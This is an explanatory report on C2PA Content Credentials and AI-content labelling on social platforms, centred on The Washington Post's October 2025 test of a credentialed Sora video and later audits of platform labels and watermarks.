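# The Washington Post's Test of C2PA Content Credentials on Social Media

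## How Content Credentials work and what platforms promised, 2021 to early 2025

Content Credentials are signed metadata attached to a photo, video or audio file that record how it was made and edited. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, writes the standard behind them. In principle, a viewer should be able to open a lifelike video's credentials and find out whether a camera or an AI model produced it. In October 2025 The Washington Post posted one AI-generated video with working credentials to eight social platforms. All eight removed the credentials, and only YouTube told viewers anything about how the video was made. How far each company broke its promises depends on what it had pledged, and the pledges differed more than a shared standard would suggest.

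The coalition dates from 2021. It brought together two older projects, the Adobe-led Content Authenticity Initiative and Project Origin, which Microsoft and the BBC led, according to *Content Credentials* (2025), a guidance sheet by the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada and Britain. C2PA announced that Google had joined its steering committee in February 2024 and OpenAI in May, and Adobe (2024) reported in September that Meta had joined too. Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, was also on the committee. So companies that governed the standard also ran some of the largest sites that credentialed files would have to pass through.

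### From prompt to manifest

When someone asks Sora, OpenAI's video generator, for a clip, the software builds a manifest before delivering the file. The manifest is the signed package that holds the file's Content Credentials. It has three parts, which C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, calls assertions, a claim and a claim signature.

Assertions are statements about the file. In a white paper, C2PA (2025) counts 20 standard kinds, two of them compulsory. An actions assertion lists what happened to the file, such as "created" or "edited". For an AI clip, it can include the digital source type, a standard field from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets metadata standards for the news industry. The value "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" means that a trained model generated the content. The same field can also sit in a file's ordinary metadata,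 outside any manifest and without a signature. IPTC noted in February 2024 that Meta's own image generator was marking its pictures with this field.

The other required assertion is the hard binding, which ties the manifest to one file with a cryptographic hash. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, and in practice nobody can find two different files that produce the same string. The software computes the hash of the video data and writes it into the assertion. If anyone later changes a single frame, the video's hash will no longer match the recorded one. Optional assertions can add more history, such as the prompt, which C2PA classes as an "input" ingredient.

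Next the software lists the assertions in the claim and signs the claim with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and a certificate ties that public key to a named company. These are X.509 certificates, the kind web browsers use to check a site's identity. They expire, so the software should also fetch a time stamp from an independent authority to prove that the claim was signed while the certificate was valid. Then it embeds the whole manifest in the video file.

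A validator, such as C2PA's public Verify tool, checks the signature to see whether anyone has altered the claim since it was signed. It hashes the file again and compares the result with h. It also checks whether the certificate traces back to an authority on C2PA's trust list. A forger can sign with a homemade certificate, but that certificate fails this check. C2PA added the trust list to its specification in January 2024 but kept only an unofficial, internal version until it opened a conformance programme to the public in 2025.

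A file that passes validation has a known signer and has not changed since it was signed, but passing does not establish that the scene in it took place. A photographer can photograph a staged event with a C2PA-enabled camera and get a valid credential. The NSA describes a manifest as containing "claims about the content by some entity who verifiably signs those claims", and C2PA says it does not judge whether those claims are true.

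This limit matters less for AI output, because the claim is "our model made this", and the company that runs the model is well placed to know and has little to gain by lying. Files without a credential are the bigger problem. The system is voluntary, and the NSA cautions that a lack of provenance information "should not automatically make media less trustworthy", since people may leave it out for privacy or other legitimate reasons. An unsigned clip might come from a phone, from a generator that never signs its output, or from Sora through a site that removed the manifest, and viewers can't tell which. The NSA also foresees credentials becoming so common that the public wrongly distrusts anything without one. Stripping credentials would make that worse, because it also removes them from genuine photographs.

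### How an upload loses the manifest

Social platforms seldom serve the exact file that a user uploads. They make smaller, more heavily compressed copies to suit different screens and connections. C2PA calls such a copy a rendition. It looks much the same to a viewer, but its bytes are different. When the manifest disappears at this step, it is usually because the encoder writes a new file and engineers haven't set it up to carry the manifest over. Losing metadata this way counts as stripping even if the platform didn't intend it.

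To keep Content Credentials valid on a compressed copy, a platform following the C2PA standard has to sign a new manifest itself. The new manifest records the resizing as an action and cites the generator's version as the "parent" ingredient. Copying the old manifest across would not work, because its hard binding holds a hash of the original data and a validator would report a mismatch. Storing the old manifest on a separate server does not help, because C2PA applies the same test to manifests outside the file. Signing new manifests is feasible, but the platform would have to run signing software on every upload and sign the results in its own name.

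A screenshot does not carry Content Credentials, because the phone or computer builds a new image from the pixels on its display and leaves out the metadata. As an optional fallback, the standard allows an invisible watermark (a machine-readable signal in the pixels) or a fingerprint of the picture to lead back to a stored copy of the manifest.

Platforms can remove credentials without acting in bad faith. IPTC complained in February 2024 that uploading pictures to Facebook and other social platforms was already one of the main ways they lost their metadata, including image descriptions, copyright notices and creators' rights as well as AI markers. C2PA likewise attributes routine removal to "legacy" platforms and to ones that cannot handle credentials. That explanation is fair for an old image pipeline, but it is weaker when the company that owns the pipeline sits on C2PA's steering committee.

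### Reading, showing and preserving

A platform that "supports" Content Credentials may read them, show them, preserve them, or do some combination of the three. Reading means that the platform's software examines the manifest when a file arrives. Showing means that viewers see a notice, such as an AI label, that someone used AI to make or alter the post. Preserving means that the credential stays with the published file, or can still be retrieved from it, so that other people can check it themselves.

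A platform can read a manifest, show an AI label, or preserve the manifest without doing the other two. It can read manifests for its own moderation without showing users the result. It can also label content as AI-generated based only on what the uploader says. *Partnering with our industry to advance AI transparency and literacy* (2024) mentions that TikTok had required users to label realistic AI content for over a year before it began to read manifests. Or a platform can pass a file through unchanged, including its manifest, without examining it.

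People scrolling through a feed mostly need the label, but a reporter checking a clip needs the manifest. So does the next platform, because people download videos from one site and post them to another. TikTok warned that its automatic labels might spread slowly at first because it could label only files that arrived with their metadata. When a platform strips manifests, any platform where the video is later posted therefore has less metadata to read.

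The difference also affects how much a viewer can find out. C2PA's display guidance describes four levels of detail, from an indicator that credentials exist to a forensic tool that shows every signature. A platform can show a simple label using data it read once and discarded, but the forensic view requires the signed manifest to be preserved somewhere. Without the manifest, viewers have to rely on what the platform tells them.

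### The pledges, platform by platform

Meta went first. On 6 February 2024, its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, told ABC's *Good Morning America* that the company would label AI images on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the coming months (Zahn, 2024, *Meta will label AI-generated images on Instagram and Facebook*). Meta planned to look for AI markers under both the C2PA and IPTC standards, and said it would detect images from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Adobe, Midjourney and Shutterstock. It would rely on uploaders to disclose AI video and audio, because generators did not yet mark those at the same scale, "so we can't yet detect those signals", as Clegg explained in remarks quoted by IT-Online. The plan does not seem to have included preserving metadata. IPTC welcomed the plan a day later and said it hoped Meta would stop stripping metadata.

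Meta's original pledge did not cover AI videos from other companies' generators, the kind of file the Post would use in its test. Meta's reason for leaving video out weakened once generators such as Sora began to sign their clips.

TikTok made the broadest pledge, on 9 May 2024. That day it began reading Content Credentials on images and videos and automatically labeling the AI-generated ones, with audio to follow. It said that over the coming months it would also attach credentials to "TikTok content", and that these would stay in place on download so that anyone could inspect them with the Verify tool. TikTok (2024) repeated all of this two weeks later in a letter to Mark Warner, a US senator who had asked what it was doing to attach credentials to media made with its products. TikTok's example of such content was AI content "made on TikTok", which amounts to a promise to sign its own output.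 It is unclear whether the company also meant to keep manifests already attached to uploaded files, but no other pledge from this period came as close to promising preservation.

LinkedIn followed in the same month with labels on images. A small C2PA tag appeared in the top corner of a picture, and viewers could tap it for more information about the image, according to Social Media Today. In a statement quoted in MediaPost's *LinkedIn Begins Labeling AI-Generated Content*, LinkedIn acknowledged that "it's not yet possible to identify and label all AI-generated content".

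In October 2024, YouTube introduced a "captured with a camera" notice for footage whose credentials trace it to a real camera. According to Adobe, Google had been exploring the idea in September. The notice can help show that footage is genuine, but it doesn't warn viewers about AI clips. Viewers could infer very little from its absence, because few cameras at the time signed what they recorded.

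Pinterest pledged in April 2025 to put AI labels on images. X had belonged to the coalition when it was Twitter, but left. Most of the promises concerned still images, and nearly all were about reading and displaying Content Credentials. TikTok was the only one of these companies that had clearly promised to use the manifest to label an AI-generated video if the manifest arrived intact.

### "Made with AI" on real photographs

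In May 2024 Meta began the first large rollout, labeling posts "Made with AI" based on markers in the image file or the uploader's disclosure. Photographers soon found the label on Instagram under real photographs that they had retouched slightly with an AI tool, a problem few platforms had anticipated in their pledges. Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, which presents Meta's case study, acknowledges that even minor AI edits triggered the label and that this surprised many creators. Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which covers content either made or only edited with AI. By October 2024 Meta's *Labeling AI Content* was reporting views and clicks for the renamed label.

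The metadata may have been correct in these cases. A manifest can record a camera's "created" entry and a later AI edit as separate actions, and C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) points developers to a white paper on recording the extent to which AI created or modified a file. Meta used the same label for images AI had created and images it had only modified, so the mistake was in how Meta displayed the metadata, not how it read it. The new label, "AI info", no longer implied that photographers had faked their work, but it was vaguer. On its face, it does not distinguish a portrait with a blemish removed from a scene that never happened.

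LinkedIn also had difficulty deciding how best to display what the credentials contained. In November 2024, its experience led Kahn to the conclusion stated in the title of *Labeling AI-generated content is not as easy as it seems*. When a platform labels too readily, people who post real pictures get angry and complain at once, while most viewers of an unlabelled synthetic video do not know they have anything to complain about.

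## The Washington Post's test of October 2025

Kevin Schaul of The Washington Post uploaded a video he knew was synthetic to eight social apps and checked what each one showed. The paper published his article, *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, on 22 October 2025. Tests like this are needed because viewers rarely notice when an AI label is missing.

Schaul took one video generated with Sora, confirmed that the file held Content Credentials, and posted it to Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube with default settings. The credentials read "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI", so a platform could have identified the video as AI-generated and OpenAI as the maker of the model by reading the manifest.

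About three weeks earlier, OpenAI had launched Sora 2 and a social app built around it. The Washington Post (2025) explained on 17 October that the "cameos" feature lets people upload a short video of their face, which Sora can then insert into invented scenes. Alexios Mantzarlis of Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, used Sora to make fake eyewitness reports from a fire at the United Nations and a hurricane in Florida, the kind of clips that were bound to end up on other platforms.

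Geoffrey Fowler was the Post's technology columnist from October 2017 until the paper's layoffs in February 2026, according to Roush's *Washington Post tech columnist Fowler among the layoffs* (2026). But the test is Schaul's, and there is no sign of a similar one by Fowler in 2024. The closest item from that year seems to be The Washington Post's *Meta’s new AI labels won’t solve the ‘Taylor Swift problem’* (2024), which discusses Meta's plan to label AI images.

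### Why checking the file mattered

A credential can easily be destroyed before the platform receives the file. *The Indicator Guide to AI labels* (Mantzarlis, 2025) found that saving an AI-generated video to a laptop or cropping it stripped the metadata that many services rely on. A tester who didn't check for this could blame a platform for removing metadata that was already gone.

Mantzarlis cropped Sora's visible, moving watermark out of his own fake fire video before briefly posting it to Instagram, LinkedIn and YouTube. Indicator reported in early October that none of the three platforms labelled it. But cropping had probably removed the manifest as well, so the result is weak evidence about whether those platforms read manifests.

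Schaul's file still had its credentials, so missing metadata can't explain why Instagram and LinkedIn again showed no label. YouTube had shown nothing on the cropped clip but put a notice on Schaul's, most likely because its software read the manifest. YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* lists three things that can trigger an automatic label: C2PA metadata, the use of YouTube's own AI tools, and detection by its internal systems. YouTube's tools didn't make this video, but internal detection is hard to rule out altogether. The two clips were also different, so this explanation is an inference from a rough comparison.

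### What each platform did

The table sets the results beside each company's connection to C2PA and what it had pledged about AI video before the test.

| Platform | Tie to C2PA | Pledge on AI video | Credential preserved? | What viewers saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | Owner Meta on steering committee | To identify it "eventually" | No | No notice |
| LinkedIn | Owner Microsoft on steering committee | General commitment to help people identify AI images and video | No | No notice |
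| Pinterest | Adopted the standard for image labels | None found; pledge covered images | No | No notice |
| Snapchat | None found | None found | No | No notice |
| TikTok | Member since 2024 | Automatic labels on AI video that arrives with credentials | No | No notice |
| X | Former member, as Twitter | None found | No | No notice |
| YouTube | Owner Google on steering committee | General aim of explaining how content was made | No | Notice in the description, with no mention of AI |

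YouTube did best, but its notice was easy to miss because it was in the video's description. The notice also didn't use the word AI. YouTube's standard label in the expanded description is headed "altered or synthetic content", which could describe either a real interview with a doctored voice or a scene generated entirely by a model. YouTube gave viewers less information than the manifest contained, which identified the video as AI-generated and named OpenAI as the issuer.

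In 2026, YouTube moved its label for photorealistic AI content, according to its *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*. The label now appears directly below the player on long videos and over the picture on Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos. Labels on animated or plainly unrealistic content stayed in the description. YouTube said it based the change on what it had learned since 2024 about which disclosures people find useful. In May 2026, it also began rolling out new detection signals so that it could label realistic AI video when the uploader had not disclosed it.

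Moving the label does not help the next platform that receives the clip, because YouTube also removed the credential. No platform in Schaul's test kept the credentials after the first upload.

### Whose pledge the result broke

Of the platforms tested, TikTok fell furthest short of its public commitments. In May 2024 it said it could "instantly recognize and label" AI content, including video, from the content's credentials. In the October 2025 test, it did not label an AI video uploaded with credentials. Its earlier warning that labels might spread slowly doesn't cover this case, because it concerned files that arrive without metadata. TikTok also stripped the video's manifest, but this is a less clear breach because its promise of durable credentials seems to have covered only content made on TikTok.

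The case against LinkedIn is weaker. Patrick Corrigan, the company's vice president for digital safety, said in May 2024 that LinkedIn wanted everyone to be able to "accurately identify AI-generated images and video", in a statement quoted by Indicator. The tag LinkedIn introduced that month was for images. So LinkedIn fell short of an aim that included video, but unlike TikTok, it doesn't seem to have promised a particular feature for video.

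Meta's commitments were less definite. Cheddar reported that in February 2024 Meta was working on standards to identify images "and eventually video and audio". When Meta joined the steering committee later that year, the Linux Foundation's *Meta Joins the C2PA Steering Committee* described it as using credentials to inform its labels on AI images. Users could easily have expected more. Laptop Mag's *Is that Instagram photo AI?* (2024) described the label as text above photos and videos detected to contain AI content, and a Facebook user who had seen it on one video might reasonably have taken its absence from another as a sign that the second contained no AI content. Still, Meta had set no date for reading credentials on other companies' video, and the Post found that it was not doing so 20 months after saying it eventually would.

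Pinterest had promised to label images, so its pledge did not cover video. X and Snapchat appear to have made no comparable promise. According to Indicator, Laurie Richardson, Google's vice president of trust and safety, said in September 2024 that the company was focused on helping people understand how content "was created and modified over time". YouTube's notice did little to meet that goal because it omitted AI, but calling it a broken promise would be an exaggeration.

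### Silence and the uploader's duty

A platform that shows no label may still have read the manifest. Andy Parsons, who runs Adobe's content authenticity work and helped to build C2PA, told Indicator the same week that many platforms read the data but that "it is sometimes used for internal purposes and not displayed to users". He expected more of them to display it in the coming months. Someone testing from outside sees only the published post, and can't tell whether the platform read the manifest. Viewers get no label either way, but the difference matters to an engineer trying to fix the problem, because a platform that already reads the manifest only needs to display the information.

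YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic AI content, and TikTok has a similar rule. Schaul's post used the default settings, so it presumably disclosed nothing, and a platform could object that this broke its rules. I think this is a weak defence of the platforms, because someone trying to deceive viewers won't disclose AI content either.

Automatic reading of manifests exists for that situation. YouTube's rules reflect this by letting creators correct most automatic labels they think are wrong, but not those based on C2PA metadata.

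### The Post's and OpenAI's interests

The Washington Post has a content partnership with OpenAI, which it disclosed in its article of 17 October. The result reflected well on OpenAI, whose generator had signed the file correctly, and badly on its competitors Google and Meta. This gives little reason to doubt the finding, because other people could repeat the test by making a Sora clip, checking its credentials and posting it themselves. The article also included unfavourable coverage of OpenAI, recalling the Post's earlier reporting that the company seemed to have built a previous version of its video technology using versions of movies and Netflix shows.

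AARP reported that OpenAI has since decided to close Sora, so repeating the test with a new clip would probably require another generator.

OpenAI used a visible "Sora" watermark as well as credentials. The watermark is part of the image, so ordinary compression doesn't remove it the way it removes a manifest, but anyone can remove it with a little effort. For NewsGuard's *OpenAI’s Sora*, testers erased it with a free online tool in about four minutes. An honest user, however, will lose the credential just by posting the file.

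### How far one clip can go

Some later accounts get the result wrong. *Platform Transparency Falters*, from a podcasting trade site, says that "most platforms" stripped or ignored key metadata, but all eight removed the credential. AI CERTs' *Video Labeling Policies Reshape Social Platforms* contains a more serious error. It says the Post's tests showed that credentials survived uploads to TikTok and disappeared when people re-shared the clips to Instagram Stories, but Schaul reported that TikTok removed them.

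Schaul's test established that TikTok's system failed on this video, but it can't establish a failure rate because it used one clip from one generator and uploaded it once to each platform. If TikTok correctly labelled 19 out of every 20 credentialed AI videos, a single upload would still have a 5% chance of being missed.

The eight results together are more informative. If every platform labelled half of the AI videos with Content Credentials it received, and each result was independent, the chance of seeing at most one label among eight uploads would be (1 + 8)/2⁸, or about 3.5%. Facebook and Instagram share an owner and may share software, so it is safer to count them as one system, which raises the chance to about 6%. The test's result would therefore be fairly surprising if the platforms were labelling even half of these videos.

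A single upload is also better evidence of whether a platform strips manifests than of whether it labels videos. A platform that re-encodes every video with the same software will tend to strip every manifest, but whether it shows a label may depend on a confidence threshold, the account's country or a feature that has reached only some users.

The test also used only one generator, which limits its findings because platforms don't treat all signed files alike. In Indicator's March 2026 audit, Pinterest detected the AI marker in OpenAI's manifests but missed the one in Google's, according to IPTC, although both companies used the same standard and vocabulary. A Google clip might therefore have produced different results in October 2025, but measuring the difference would have required a test with several generators and many more uploads.

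## Larger audits, October 2025 to September 2026

Indicator published a larger test in the same week as the Post's. Over three weeks, it made 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled content from its own in-app tool but no other AI videos, so its failure to label the Post's single Sora clip was probably not due to chance. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, though labelling it required no other company's cooperation.

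Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 on the same five platforms, using more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. The device used for the upload also affected the result.

LinkedIn and Pinterest both scored 67% but missed different companies' files. According to IPTC, LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta, while Pinterest recognised OpenAI's and Meta's files but missed Google's. Each recognised files from two of the three generators, which comes to 67% if Indicator used similar numbers of files from each. The score therefore depends heavily on which generators the auditor chooses, since LinkedIn would have scored 100% on a sample without Meta's files and zero on a sample of only Meta's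 files.

### Ten generators in September 2026

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of generators in *Drowning in AI Slop*. On 21 September 2026 they asked ten popular AI tools for a "hyperrealistic" image and video of a person walking down the street. Some tools could make only one of the two, which left 17 files. The researchers inspected each file with a metadata viewer, the Verify tool, and OpenAI's and Google's own checkers. Then they posted all the files from an empty account to Instagram, TikTok and X, and the eight videos to YouTube. After 24 hours the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%.

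The table shows how many uploads from each tool received a label. An asterisk means the labels seem to have appeared only in the post's description, which takes a click or two to open. SynthID is Google's invisible watermark.

| Tool | Machine-readable marking | Instagram | TikTok | X | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | C2PA, SynthID | 2/2 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 1/1 |
| Grok | C2PA | 2/2 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 0/1 |
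| OpenAI | C2PA; SynthID on the image | 2/2 | 0/2 | 2/2 | 0/1 |
| CapCut | C2PA | 2/2* | 2/2 | 0/2 | 1/1 |
| Adobe | C2PA | 2/2* | 1/2 | 0/2 | 1/1* |
| Runway | C2PA, SynthID | 1/1 | 0/1 | 1/1 | – |
| Meta AI | IPTC field | 1/1 | 1/1 | 0/1 | – |
| HappyHorse | "AIGC" metadata tag | 1/1* | 1/1 | 0/1 | 1/1 |
| Kling AI | "AIGC" metadata tag | 0/2 | 1/2 | 0/2 | 0/1 |
| Luma | None | 1/2* | 0/2 | 0/2 | 1/1 |
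| All | | 14/17 | 10/17 | 7/17 | 5/8 |

The paper's abstract gives a rate of 61% for content carrying standard provenance signals, but this includes two Luma files that had only a visible watermark. Without them, the rate is 34 of 52, or 65%. Instagram labelled the Luma image and YouTube labelled the Luma video, so both platforms must have some way of detecting AI content besides reading metadata.

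Instagram ranks first only if labels in the description count. It labelled 8 of 17 files on the post itself, where someone scrolling would see the label, while TikTok labelled 10 and X labelled 7.

Before deleting the posts, the researchers downloaded what they could and ran the same checks again. Most of the original markings were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's checkers could still find. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file, both as ordinary metadata and as a credential that the Verify tool could read. This comes close to the durable credentials TikTok promised in May 2024, but it covers only the posts that TikTok manages to label. Some YouTube downloads also contained C2PA data.

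These uploads show how platforms treat files with intact markings. To see what people see in their feeds, the team also collected 10,722 posts in late August, using 15 general keywords such as "war", "police" and "climate" and five about AI itself. Three of the researchers examined a random 500 by hand. Among the 400 posts from the general keywords, they found 43 deepfakes, defined under EU guidelines as realistic synthetic content that could pass for authentic. Of those, 14 (33%) had a platform label, including labels that creators had added themselves. Some of these videos had probably lost their markings before anyone posted them. Across all the keywords, the deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

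With only 43 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 48% from sampling error alone. The researchers also coded a post as synthetic only if it had clear visual signs, so they will have missed some of the most convincing fakes. Five posts they had coded as unclear or as showing no signs of AI carried a platform's AI label.

### Why 33% and 61% do not make a trend

The rise from 33% in October 2025 to 61% in September 2026 does not measure how much the platforms improved. LinkedIn and Pinterest, which led in March, were not in the September test, and X was not in either of Indicator's tests. The September result includes Kling and Luma, which Indicator's March audit did not use, and is based on far fewer posts. YouTube's 63% is five videos out of eight, so one different outcome would have changed it by more than 12 points.

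Narrower comparisons are more reliable. Indicator tested the same five platforms twice, and all but Instagram labelled a larger share the second time. Google had also begun to attach C2PA metadata more consistently. In March, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled all the OpenAI content they received. This was an improvement for LinkedIn and Pinterest, which had shown nothing on the Post's clip from OpenAI's Sora five months earlier.

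Instagram's labelling seems to have improved later. In March 2026, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, wrote in its ruling *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* that Meta could still automatically label only images, as in its 2024 plan. The case concerned a fake video of destruction in Haifa that drew more than 700,000 views on Facebook without a label. In September, Instagram automatically labelled six of the eight test videos, three of them only in the description. It also labelled all 11 files with verifiable Content Credentials, though IPTC had concluded in March that Instagram did not seem to read C2PA data at all.

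Part of the September test closely resembled the Post's. OpenAI had decided to close Sora, but the researchers could still use the Sora 2 model through the company's developer playground. Their video carried valid credentials. Instagram and X labelled it, but TikTok and YouTube did not. In the Post's test, YouTube had been the only one of these four to show viewers anything, and in March it had labelled every OpenAI file. One video cannot establish that YouTube got worse, but the missing label means that the perfect score in March cannot be taken as a permanent fix.

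### Following one image through the chain

In the September test, the only marking found on the Meta AI picture was the value "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", which Meta's software wrote into the file's ordinary metadata. The software attached no C2PA manifest, so the Verify tool found no credentials. Neither OpenAI's nor Google's checker found a watermark, and the picture had no visible mark. A platform that read only C2PA manifests would have found no marking.

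Instagram and TikTok labelled the picture, but X did not. TikTok's label was unexpected because the only detection methods it names publicly rely on C2PA metadata or the use of its own AI effects, and neither applied here. TikTok had also failed to recognise Meta AI's images in March. Either it had started reading the IPTC field since then or it detected the picture some other way.

If someone saves the picture from X and posts it to Instagram, X's processing has probably removed the field. Instagram may therefore not label the picture, although it did when the picture came straight from Meta AI. A copy saved from TikTok would probably carry TikTok's own credential, which another platform could read.

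Meta could have avoided some of this by attaching a manifest when it generated the picture. The Oversight Board called reports that Meta was applying the standard inconsistently to its own AI output "concerning" and recommended adding Content Credentials at creation. But X also missed a plain, standard field, as did LinkedIn and YouTube in March.

IPTC recommends that generators write the field both inside a manifest and in the ordinary metadata. OpenAI and Google already use IPTC's vocabulary, but only inside their manifests. In March, Instagram seemed to read only the ordinary metadata and LinkedIn only the manifest, so neither could recognise everything. Writing the field in both places would have solved that problem for still images with little effort.

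OpenAI and Google used different versions of the C2PA specification, and Pinterest's software could handle only OpenAI's simpler metadata. If Google had filled in the ordinary metadata field, Pinterest would have detected its images that way, but Pinterest's C2PA software would still have needed fixing.

### Signals that platforms read but do not show

The OpenAI files on TikTok are harder to explain, because they had valid credentials and TikTok labelled credentialed files from Gemini, Grok and CapCut, a video editor made by TikTok's owner. TikTok may have failed to parse OpenAI's manifests, or it may have read them and shown nothing. Parsons told Indicator that platforms sometimes do the latter.

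Under Meta's rules, when signals indicate that someone modified a picture with AI rather than generating it, the label appears only in the post's options menu. This spares photographers the misleading label they complained about in 2024, but a photo with an invented person added to it may look unlabelled in the feed.

Such hidden notices are common. In the 10,722 posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues collected, only 60% of Instagram's AI labels were directly visible, compared with 82% on YouTube and 100% on TikTok and X. For posts with hidden labels, the platform has already identified the AI content and only has to move the notice to where people will see it.

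### How the companies responded

Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute Indicator's October findings. They declined to comment on the record, but said on background that labelling was a work in progress and would improve. Google, LinkedIn and OpenAI did not respond to repeated requests for comment. Claire Leibowicz of Partnership on AI told Indicator that companies facing genuine technical obstacles should name them so others could help solve them.

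The Oversight Board acknowledged that some generators attach no metadata and that users can easily remove it before posting, obstacles outside Meta's control. These probably explain many of the unlabelled deepfakes in people's feeds, but not why platforms missed test files whose markings the auditors had just checked, or why Meta's own generator left out the manifest.

Meta replied to the Board's recommendations on 8 May 2026. Board co-chair Khaled Mansour reported in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* that the company said it was exploring stronger content credentials, more robust watermarks and better detection tools. Meta declined to write separate rules for AI content. Mansour thought partial implementation was "not good enough".

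Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms "have the talent to implement C2PA tomorrow" and lacked only the will. He has a strong case that platforms could quickly start reading the IPTC field, since this requires no cryptography and Pinterest was already doing it. Signing a new manifest on every upload would likely take longer than he suggests.

### Hundreds of millions of labels

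Meta's own figures look far better than the audits' results. Between 1 and 29 October 2024, Meta counted more than 360 million labelled items on Facebook, over 330 million on Instagram and over 730,000 on Threads. It included only items whose "AI info" label had appeared on someone's screen. On Instagram, the labels appeared more than a trillion times.

These totals show that Meta was labelling on a huge scale, but not what share of AI content it caught, because Meta did not estimate how many AI posts there were overall. For example, 360 million labels would mean 90% coverage if Facebook users saw 400 million AI items that month, but only 10% if they saw 3.6 billion. The totals also combine AI-generated content with pictures that people had only edited with AI.

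Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* mentions "hundreds of billions" of items produced on Facebook and Instagram in that quarter, but that figure covers everything people made, with or without AI. EU law requires platforms to submit their moderation decisions to a public database, but Rijsbosch and colleagues found no way to filter it for labelling decisions.

The researchers' own large collection has the same limitation. They found AI labels on 34% of the Instagram posts and 5% of the X posts, but Instagram may have labelled a larger share of its AI content or simply had more of it. This is why the researchers had to examine 500 posts by hand. Auditors upload files they made themselves so that they know how many are synthetic, though a few dozen or a few hundred uploads cannot represent everything on a platform.

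Meta's figures are more useful as evidence of how rarely people click. On Facebook, users acted on the label about 26 million times in about 380 billion views, or roughly once in every 15,000 views. Clicking a label for more detail is different from opening a menu to look for one, but people who see no hint that a picture involves AI have even less reason to look.

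## Whether watermarks, laws and preserved credentials would solve the problem

An AI video can go unlabelled because its markings were lost before the platform checked for them, or because the platform received them but didn't tell viewers. Invisible watermarks address lost markings, but they can't make a platform disclose what it finds.

### Signals inside the picture

A watermark can help recover a lost manifest if the generator stores a copy of the manifest in an online database when it makes the picture. The watermark is an identifier that the generator adds to the pixels as faint changes spread across the image. A platform may compress the picture and drop the embedded manifest, but the identifier often survives because it is part of the picture. A checking tool can then decode the identifier and use it to retrieve the manifest from the database.

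A fingerprint does the same job without altering the picture. Software computes a short summary of how the picture looks and stores it beside the manifest. Unlike the hashes in hard bindings, the fingerprints of similar pictures are similar, so a tool can search for the closest match to a compressed copy. But the tool occasionally matches two different pictures that look alike.

C2PA calls both methods soft bindings. The recovered manifest still has a valid signature, but its hard binding doesn't match the compressed file. A viewer learns what the signer claimed about the original, but has to judge by eye whether the copy shows the same thing. Someone also has to maintain the database for as long as people might want to check the picture.

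OpenAI adopted a simpler approach in May 2026, announcing in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* that images from ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex and its developer interface would carry Google's SynthID watermark as well as Content Credentials. The company added audio in July and began expanding the work to text in the EU in October. According to OpenAI, SynthID indicates that an image came from OpenAI, while the manifest holds the details. A platform could still label a screenshot from the watermark alone, but a reporter could not use it to find out when someone made the image or how they edited it.

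OpenAI also released a public tool that looks for both signals, and since July developers have been able to run the same check from their own software. A social platform could use it to screen uploads that arrive without metadata. If the tool finds neither signal, the result is inconclusive. OpenAI warns that the image may predate the watermark, or that compression, cropping and other edits may have degraded the watermark. Finding a signal doesn't establish that the image is accurate or shown in its proper context.

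The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* pointed out that these measures cover only OpenAI's own products. Google's reach is wider. *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026) reported Google's count of more than 100 billion watermarked images and videos, and ARY News' *Google SynthID AI watermarking expands to Chrome and Search* listed Nvidia, ElevenLabs and Kakao among its other partners. Someone intent on deception can still choose a generator outside this group.

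OpenAI's use of SynthID wouldn't have helped the Post's clip, because OpenAI lists the watermark for images and audio but not for video. Google already watermarks videos, so the technology isn't what limits OpenAI's coverage. Platforms also may not label a file that carries both Content Credentials and a watermark, as OpenAI's image on TikTok showed.

### Three answers about one photograph

Google has not opened a public SynthID portal, so people who want to check a picture have mostly had to ask its chatbot, Gemini. In January 2026, for *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide*, reporters at The Intercept asked Gemini about a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears during her arrest, which the White House had posted on X. Less than an hour earlier, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had posted the same scene with Levy Armstrong looking composed.

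Gemini first answered that, based on SynthID, Google's AI had probably generated or modified all or part of the crying picture. It gave the same answer for a cropped and re-encoded copy, and The Intercept published a story relying on the result. When the reporters asked again later that day, Gemini called the picture an authentic photograph and did not mention SynthID. Less than an hour later, on the third attempt, it cited SynthID and answered that Google's AI had not made the image. Google's staff could not reproduce the first answer and never explained the discrepancy.

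The second answer was wrong, since the White House did not dispute that the picture was doctored. The first and third answers contradict each other, and The Intercept could not independently check whether the first wrongly reported a watermark or the third missed one.

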